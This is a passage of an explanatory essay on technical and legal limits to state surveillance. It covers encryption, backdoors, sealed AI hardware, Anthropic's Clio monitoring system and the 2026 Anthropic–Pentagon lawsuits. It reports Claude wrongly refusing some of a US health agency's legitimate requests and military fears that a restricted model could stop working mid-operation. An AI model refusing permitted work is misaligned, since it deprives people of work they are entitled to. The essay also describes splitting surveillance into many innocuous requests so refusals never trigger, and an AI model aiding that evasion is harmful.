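Legislators can remove this protection by requiring companies to keep more data, as Russia does and Canada's Bill C-34 would. But such a law cannot recover what people said before it took effect.

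Deleting data on a schedule gives the same protection to anything older than the deadline. A company can do this routinely, whereas most of the Dutch resistance members who attacked the Amsterdam registry died for destroying part of its archive. But outsiders usually can't check that a company has deleted something, and a court can order it to stop deleting. In May 2025, a US judge hearing a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have erased within 30 days of a user deleting them. The order lasted until late September and suspended deletion for hundreds of millions of people, though the judge wanted only to preserve evidence about copying.

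### What end-to-end encryption protects

Signal and WhatsApp prevent the companies that carry messages from reading them. The apps also change their encryption keys constantly and delete the old ones, a practice called forward secrecy. An agency that has recorded years of encrypted traffic therefore cannot decrypt it by seizing a phone and its current keys, though it can still read whatever the owner has left on the phone.

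The weak point of a technical safeguard is the company that writes the software, because a government can try to force it to remove the safeguard. After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, a court ordered Apple in 2016 to write a version of its operating system that would let the FBI guess the passcode of an attacker's iPhone without the phone erasing its data. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case when it found another way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether the government could force a company to weaken its own product.

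A messaging company could secretly add the police to a conversation as a "ghost user", because it runs the directory that tells each phone which keys to encrypt to. Apple and WhatsApp have introduced public logs that help phones notice an unexpected key, but the logs don't prevent a company from adding one.

A company can also withdraw end-to-end encryption. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering end-to-end encrypted iCloud backups to new users in Britain, after press reports that the government had secretly ordered it to provide access. The withdrawal was public, so users knew the protection was no longer available.

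### Why an access key is hard to reserve for the police

Governments have often asked for encryption that only they can undo. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while the government held copies of the keys. The proposal failed, and when officials revived the idea two decades later, *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) set out the technical case against it.

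They argue in part that giving the police access would reverse good practice. Forward secrecy protects people because phones destroy their keys, but an access system would have to store those keys or an equivalent. That store would become one of the most valuable targets in the world, since a thief could use it to read everyone's messages. Access would also add complexity, and complicated systems have more flaws. A company that sells phones in many countries would face the same demand from each of them, including those that jail journalists.

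Supporters of access reply that companies already guard valuable secrets, such as the keys they use to sign software updates. The comparison is only partly fair, because a company signs updates fairly rarely, whereas thousands of police forces would want to use an access system every day. Stolen signing keys also tend to leave evidence, such as a fraudulent program that somebody eventually finds, while someone who quietly decrypts messages with a stolen access key leaves none.

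In 2004, intruders repurposed the lawful wiretap functions built into Vodafone's phone switches in Greece. They planted hidden software that turned the functions on and kept the taps out of the records. For months, the software copied calls to and from about 100 people, including the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, to a set of prepaid phones. Vodafone did not have the system that police would have used to order taps, so nobody was checking for them. The company found the software in March 2005, after a fault in it stopped some text messages from arriving, but nobody has been convicted.

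A similar problem came to light in the United States in 2024. Hackers linked to the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several of the country's largest phone companies. A 1994 law requires these companies to build their networks so that police can tap calls. According to US officials, the hackers copied information about court-ordered surveillance requests, which could reveal which suspected spies the United States was watching. They also took large numbers of call records, and the calls and texts of a small number of people, mainly in government and politics. That December, officials advised Americans to use end-to-end encrypted apps.

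Neither case proves that every access system will fail. The Salt Typhoon hackers also exploited ordinary weaknesses in network equipment, so they could have done much of the damage even if the networks had no wiretapping function. Still, in both countries, foreign or unknown intruders used the tapping equipment for months before its owners noticed.

### Hash lists that outsiders can check

A scanner for child-abuse images relies on a list that the public cannot inspect. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents three cryptographic checks for scanners of this kind in which the service learns only about matching pictures.

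Under the first check, outside groups certify the list, and anyone can verify that they approved it. This is a stronger form of Apple's promise to use only hashes from organisations in two countries, because users would no longer have to rely on the company's word. The check still depends on the groups being independent of one another and of the government.

The second lets the service prove that a particular lawful picture is not on the list without revealing what is on it. A campaign group could submit its protest poster and get an answer it could trust. This might also expose an abuse image that someone had altered to match a political photo, which an auditor would miss. But the check works only if somebody asks about the right picture, and a government can choose ones that nobody outside has thought to check.

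The third guarantees that users eventually find out if the system wrongly matched one of their pictures. Notices to the people affected would make a secret search for posters harder to hide, although reviewers who were in on the plan might count a poster as a correct match, and then the user would get no notice.

Scheffler and colleagues accept that technology alone cannot fully settle whether people should trust the list or the software that uses it. The three checks, like the audited list that Levy and Robinson propose, would not stop a parliament from openly adding a category. The checks also offer little help with classifiers.

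### Warrants that leave a public trace

Most proposals for police access to encrypted data rely on a master key and on people not misusing it. In *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer (2021) asked whether cryptography could ensure that police access leaves a trace.

In one design, the police describe the messages they want and ask a judge for a digital warrant. To activate it, they must post a proof and a summary of the warrant on a public ledger that nobody can later edit. The proof shows that the warrant obeys a policy everyone agreed on in advance. Kaptchuk, in *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors*, suggests that such a policy might allow only warrants that name individuals, or that last a short time. The summary could leave out the suspect's name.

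Before sending a message, each phone fetches the latest post from the ledger and encrypts the message twice. The recipient can always open one copy. The police can open the other only if a third function, *θ*, determines from details such as the sender that the warrant covers the message. Otherwise their copy reveals nothing. A spy who stole the police's keys still could not read messages in secret, because the system would still require a public post.

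This design partly answers the European Court of Human Rights' objection in the Telegram case that nobody could confine a backdoor to suspects. It covers only messages sent after the police activate a warrant, much like a traditional wiretap. But after a murder, detectives usually want the messages sent before it. A system that opened old messages would need either a master key or encryption that unlocks when someone proves that a warrant has been published. Green and colleagues prove that any accountable system for old messages could be used to build such encryption, a general version of which probably cannot exist. They conclude that access to past messages may be inherently open to abuse.

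They also stress that their system makes abuse detectable but not impossible, and they do not recommend deploying it. A government with compliant judges could openly activate a thousand warrants against its critics. If the system's policy blocked this, the government could order companies to ship an update with a looser policy. A public trace deters officials who fear exposure, such as the FBI staff who searched for protesters' names, far more than it deters a government that wants its critics to know it is watching.

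Abuse also happens under the present system. Kleppmann (2021), in *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors*, points out that police who cannot break encryption turn to ghost users or to software flaws unknown to the manufacturer, and that neither method leaves an accountable record. An open mechanism with safeguards might do less harm. The Pegasus cases support the point about hidden methods. But an open mechanism would reduce harm only if the police gave up those methods, and no cryptographic design can force them to do so.

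Another approach is to make each search take significant resources. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019) proposes a design in which police would need a warrant and physical possession of the phone, and would have to spend money or staff time on each device. That would restore the kind of practical limit the Stasi faced when reading letters. Green and colleagues doubt that police would accept deliberate obstacles to legitimate investigations, and think the requirement to hold the device would be hard to extend to messages. A rich state could also afford to search many phones.

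### Sealed hardware for chatbots

End-to-end encryption can't hide a conversation from the chatbot's provider, so companies have begun running models inside a sealed part of a server's hardware that the operator's staff cannot look into. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone. Meta announced a similar system for WhatsApp's AI features in April 2025, and Google followed that November. Confer, a chatbot from Signal's co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, uses the same principle.

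The chip computes a hash of the program running in the sealed area and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The user's device checks the signature and, in Apple's system, looks for the hash in a public log of approved software. It sends the text only after these checks, encrypted so that only the sealed area can decrypt it. The program replies, then discards the conversation. If the hardware is secure, a police officer with a warrant would find no stored conversation to collect. Researchers can examine the published software for hidden functions.

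Hardware protections can be broken. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company showed that a device costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract secret keys from sealed areas on recent Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the server, which would stop most hackers but not the company that owns the building or a government that sends officers there. A state could also compel the chip maker to sign a false statement about what a server is running, or the app maker to ship an update that skips the check.

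A company that also wants to catch dangerous users faces a harder problem. In November 2025 OpenAI said it planned to encrypt ChatGPT messages so that even it could not read them. It also planned automated systems to pass the most serious threats to a small team of reviewers. A classifier could do this from inside the sealed area, releasing only the conversations it flagged. Most users would gain much more privacy, but whoever controlled the classifier would decide which conversations came out, as with a scanner on a phone. A public log would show that the program had changed, but outsiders would struggle to tell what a retrained classifier would flag.

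### Clio and what it still exposes

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study how people use Claude without anyone reading their chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *Clio*. One model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries into clusters, such as "help with high-school maths", and discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example. Another model then writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, and a final check removes any that contain private information.

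Tamkin and colleagues tested these layers on 5,000 conversations with an automated auditor that scored privacy from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10 per cent of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2. The share fell to 1.5 per cent after the first summaries, and no cluster description scored below 4. The auditor was a language model, though it had classified 98 per cent of 1,237 test examples correctly.

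In 2026 Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only the clusters and counts. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). However, they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

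Readers can also work out small numbers from published percentages. If a cluster has 100 conversations, with 70 per cent in one category and 29 per cent in another, a single conversation falls into the remaining category. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm unless it helps to identify someone.

A deliberate attack is more worrying. Annamalai and colleagues ran their own copy of Clio on a mix of real, invented and planted chats. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history in up to 65 per cent of the invented target chats, and were almost never wrong when they named a disease. Checks by a language model missed major leaks. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical on the real system, because an outsider would have to plant chats without knowing when a study would take its random sample. The success rate also fell as the number of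 chats grew, so the danger to any one user is probably small today. But Clio relies on several imperfect filters and lacks the mathematical guarantee of privacy that some rival systems offer. Its privacy could weaken as more outsiders learn the details of studies in advance.

The larger gap is Anthropic's own use of Clio. When its safety staff run Clio to find abuse, they turn off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small authorised group can trace results back to individual accounts. These searches have caught networks of automated accounts producing spam, which staff could not have detected from any single conversation. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about American politics and voting, ran Clio on them and reviewed the clusters for misuse. Most of the election-related activity it removed was campaigning, such as writing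 campaign material, which its rules forbid.

Anthropic published that exercise and had a good reason to look for election interference. But a government looking for opposition organisers would also want to select conversations by political topic, group them and trace a group to its members. The Imperial audit doesn't address this risk because its threat model excludes Anthropic's internal use. Access rules and company policy limit that use, and management could change them without altering the software much.

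Clio can't replace the monitoring of individuals either. It finds patterns across many conversations, so it would miss one person planning one attack.

### What investigators lose

| Design | What a hostile government would need | What legitimate investigators lose |
|---|---|---|
| Not collecting, or deleting early | A law or order to keep records from now on | Evidence from before they had a suspect |
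| End-to-end encryption | A changed app, or the phone itself | The content of wiretaps and scans on servers |
| Verifiable hash lists | Compliant certifiers, or a new law | Abuse images that nobody has listed |
| Traceable warrants | Compliant judges and no fear of publicity | Messages sent before the warrant |
| Sealed hardware | Changed software or physical access | The provider's warnings about dangerous users |
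| Clio with its privacy layers on | An order to switch them off | Lone offenders |

The designs that would best protect private speech from a hostile government also hinder investigators the most, because they make the data unavailable to everyone. Neither the secret police nor a detective looking for a missing child can read a deleted chat. Designs that keep some access for the detective, such as a classifier that can release flagged chats, leave in place a mechanism that someone else could repurpose.

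Levy and Robinson believe that a combination of techniques could protect privacy and children while still letting the police act, although they say some of those techniques need more research. Their case is strongest when someone in the conversation wants help. A child can report an adult's encrypted messages, and a frightened woman can show hers to detectives, without anyone needing a master key. Encryption protects offenders most when everyone in the conversation is willing, as when abusers trade pictures.

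Green and colleagues add that determined criminals can write their own encryption software, so an access system might miss them while exposing everyone else. But many offenders are careless, like the Florida man who described his plan to ChatGPT, a service that openly monitors for threats.

A chatbot conversation is a hard case because no other person is there to report it. If the Tumbler Ridge shooter had used a fully sealed chatbot, OpenAI's staff would never have seen the messages they argued about. The model could still direct the user to a crisis service, as the Canadian bill would require. That might help someone in despair but would do little to stop someone who had already decided to kill.

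## Can AI companies refuse to let their models be used for mass surveillance?

Most technical safeguards last only as long as the company that built them wants to keep them. A company can also limit how its customers, including governments, use its models. Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon on the condition that the Pentagon not use it for mass surveillance of Americans, and in 2026 that condition led to two lawsuits.

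### The demand for "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser rules than the public and could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of what followed.

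In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put similar wording into all its AI contracts.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

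Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He pointed out that the two threats were contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official handling the negotiations, had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

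### What the law already forbids

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that it was already illegal. On this view, Anthropic's condition added only a private company's right to interpret it. On the same view, courts and Congress exist to stop the military from breaking the law, and a commander should not have to consult a supplier's terms of service during an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception.

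Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he argued that much of the surveillance he feared is legal, because agencies may buy Americans' location and browsing records without a warrant and use AI to combine them. A promise to obey the law would not rule out this kind of surveillance.

Parnell's claim holds for tapping Americans' phones without a court order, but not for buying their location data. Some conservatives have made the same point. *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by policy analyst John Peluso, argues that existing law would prevent a Chinese-style "datastate". But it also warns that the government could use purchased data to assemble a register of gun owners without having to ask whether a gun registry was lawful.

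If the Pentagon did not want to watch Americans in this way, the clause would have made little practical difference to it. But accepting the clause might have encouraged every other supplier to add its own conditions.

Anthropic's condition was also narrower than the public argument suggested. It protected Americans, and Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. As the Section 702 searches showed, data collected on foreigners includes messages from Americans who write to them. An analyst could probably use Claude to summarise those messages without breaking the condition. Amodei's statement gives no threshold at which surveillance becomes "mass".

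### Two labels and two rulings

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | Section 3252, dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function |
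| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the label for the time being | 8 April: refused to pause the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August: label unlawful | 25 September: label lawful, by two votes to one |
| Latest state | Ruling still in effect in late September | Request for a rehearing undecided on 20 November |

In San Francisco, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and she struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Michael completed the Pentagon's written case, a four-page memo, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. By August the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model through a backdoor. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its only remaining argument was that it distrusted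 the company, largely because of what Anthropic had told the press.

Appeals judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao in Washington reached a different result under the broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises their reasoning. They accepted that Anthropic might have noble motives, but held that the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it had no remote switch, but the judges replied that it still shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version for ever. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that they also took seriously the possibility that a restricted model might stop working during a military operation.

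Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the defence secretary's demands and risking the designation.

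The two courts can both be right about their own statutes, and the Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the courts disagree about motive. Lin found that the government was punishing criticism, while the Washington majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term. The Pentagon's email of 4 March is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, but it fits an attempt to make Anthropic sign. On that reading, the Pentagon wanted the term and used a security label to get it, which would support part of each court's account.

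On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, as Vincent (2026) reported for the defence news site DefenseScoop. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

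Neither court had to decide whether the surveillance that worried Anthropic would be legal. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier. Even a complete victory would therefore protect Anthropic from punishment but would not stop the Pentagon from using another company's model for the same work.

### What OpenAI and other companies agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It agreed to allow all lawful uses of its models but said the contract reflected its opposition to domestic mass surveillance. Axios reported that the deal did not explicitly forbid the use of purchased data, the gap Amodei had complained about. After public criticism, OpenAI said it had added a ban on deliberately monitoring Americans, including with commercially purchased data, and that the contract did not cover intelligence agencies such as the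 NSA.

On paper, the amended contract gave OpenAI much of what Anthropic had wanted on surveillance. But its ban on deliberate monitoring probably doesn't cover Americans' messages that agencies pick up while watching foreigners, because officials describe that collection as incidental. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was criticising a direct competitor that had just taken his customer, so his opinion deserves somewhat less weight.

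OpenAI said it would run its models on cloud servers with its own safeguards, which might help it notice a breach. Lin found, by contrast, that Anthropic's limit was purely contractual, and that the company could neither see the Pentagon's prompts nor enforce the limit technically.

Other companies' rules vary in whom they protect and how long they last. In 2018 Google pledged not to build surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms, but it removed the pledge from its AI principles in February 2025. Microsoft says it does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, a policy that, as worded, protects people in every country.

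Microsoft has enforced a rule against mass surveillance at least once. In August 2025 journalists revealed that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft learned of the problem from the press because it does not look at what such customers store. It investigated, and in September it cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services. The unit had reportedly already begun moving the recordings elsewhere, so the surveillance probably continued without Microsoft.

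### What a refusal can prevent

A company can build a refusal into its model, which gives it more force than a clause in a contract. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which rejected some of the agency's requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. But training a model to reject mass surveillance is harder than training it to reject questions about dangerous germs. An agency can split the work into millions of small requests, each asking for a summary of one person's travel or contacts, and any one of them could come from an ordinary detective. Only someone who can see all the requests together can recognise the surveillance, and Anthropic could not see any of the Pentagon's requests.

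Built-in refusals also worry military customers more, since they can malfunction at a critical moment. The Washington majority relied partly on this risk when it upheld the label.

A company can change its mind, as Google did. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations, and new owners or managers could drop the rest. Anthropic says the label cost it billions of dollars in business in the months before its public share offering, and a weaker company might have given in. The government did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. If it had, a court might have had to decide whether the state can force a company to supply a model without its usual limits.

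The Pentagon quickly found alternatives to Claude. By September, it expected to finish moving its classified work to other companies' models within weeks (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Models that anyone can download are even harder to withhold, because their developers cannot take them back. The user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement described teams running such models on their own computers. The best downloadable models trail the leading ones, but sorting messages does not require the best model.

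A company's refusal to let the state use its models for mass surveillance also does little to protect its own users from monitoring. Anthropic monitors the public's chats with Claude, as the Florida arrest showed. On the Pentagon's version, a limited monitor recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not read. There are good reasons to keep classified work from a supplier, but the company could detect a threat in a private citizen's chat and could not tell whether the Pentagon was carrying out the mass surveillance that Anthropic had forbidden.

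### Should companies have a veto?

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The Washington majority similarly held that weighing the risks belongs to the president and the defence secretary. People who dislike the present government can also raise this objection. A company that can withhold a vital tool over surveillance could also withhold it to protect its owner from a tax investigation, or to punish a government whose labour laws it dislikes, and voters cannot remove its managers.

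Declining to sell is much weaker than a veto because the government can buy from someone else. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. A supplier's power comes closer to a veto when it has no real competitors, or when officials must call it for permission. Anthropic presumably offered to consider exceptions to show flexibility, but the offer gave the Pentagon its best argument. A company can more easily defend conditions that it publishes before signing and that give it no power to intervene afterwards.

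Some defenders of refusal accept that no single company should decide, and argue that several companies refusing independently would make abuse harder. Whether this works depends on what the government needs from the companies. Suppose each company independently has a 50 per cent chance of refusing. The table shows the chance that refusals stop the surveillance project.

| Number of companies | The government needs only one of them | The government needs all of them |
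|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 13% | 88% |
| 5 | 3% | 97% |

If *n* companies each refuse independently with probability *r*, the chance that all of them refuse is *r*ⁿ, and the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The first chance is mostly the relevant one for developers of language models, since a government needs only one willing supplier. Companies that carry people's messages are closer to the second case, because each holds conversations that no other company has. When the NSA copied Americans' telegrams, a refusal by any one telegraph company would have kept that company's telegrams out of the agency's hands. A government can still get a court order against a company that refuses, but it has to justify the order to a judge.

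Companies' real decisions are not independent either. Henderson's warning implies that punishing one company makes the next less likely to refuse. Employees can push companies toward refusing. Staff at Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

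Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, told Axios that a democracy should not leave these rules to either the Pentagon or a company. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to want full control within the law, but blamed the lack of clear rules for much of the distrust. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who saw no regulatory vacuum, attributed the dispute mainly to personalities and politics.

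Congress could settle the main disagreement about surveillance by requiring a warrant before agencies buy or search Americans' data. "All lawful uses" would then exclude much of what Anthropic feared, and the Pentagon could accept the limit without letting a supplier set its rules. Such a law would also bind agencies that buy from companies that don't object to surveillance, or that run a downloaded model on their own computers.
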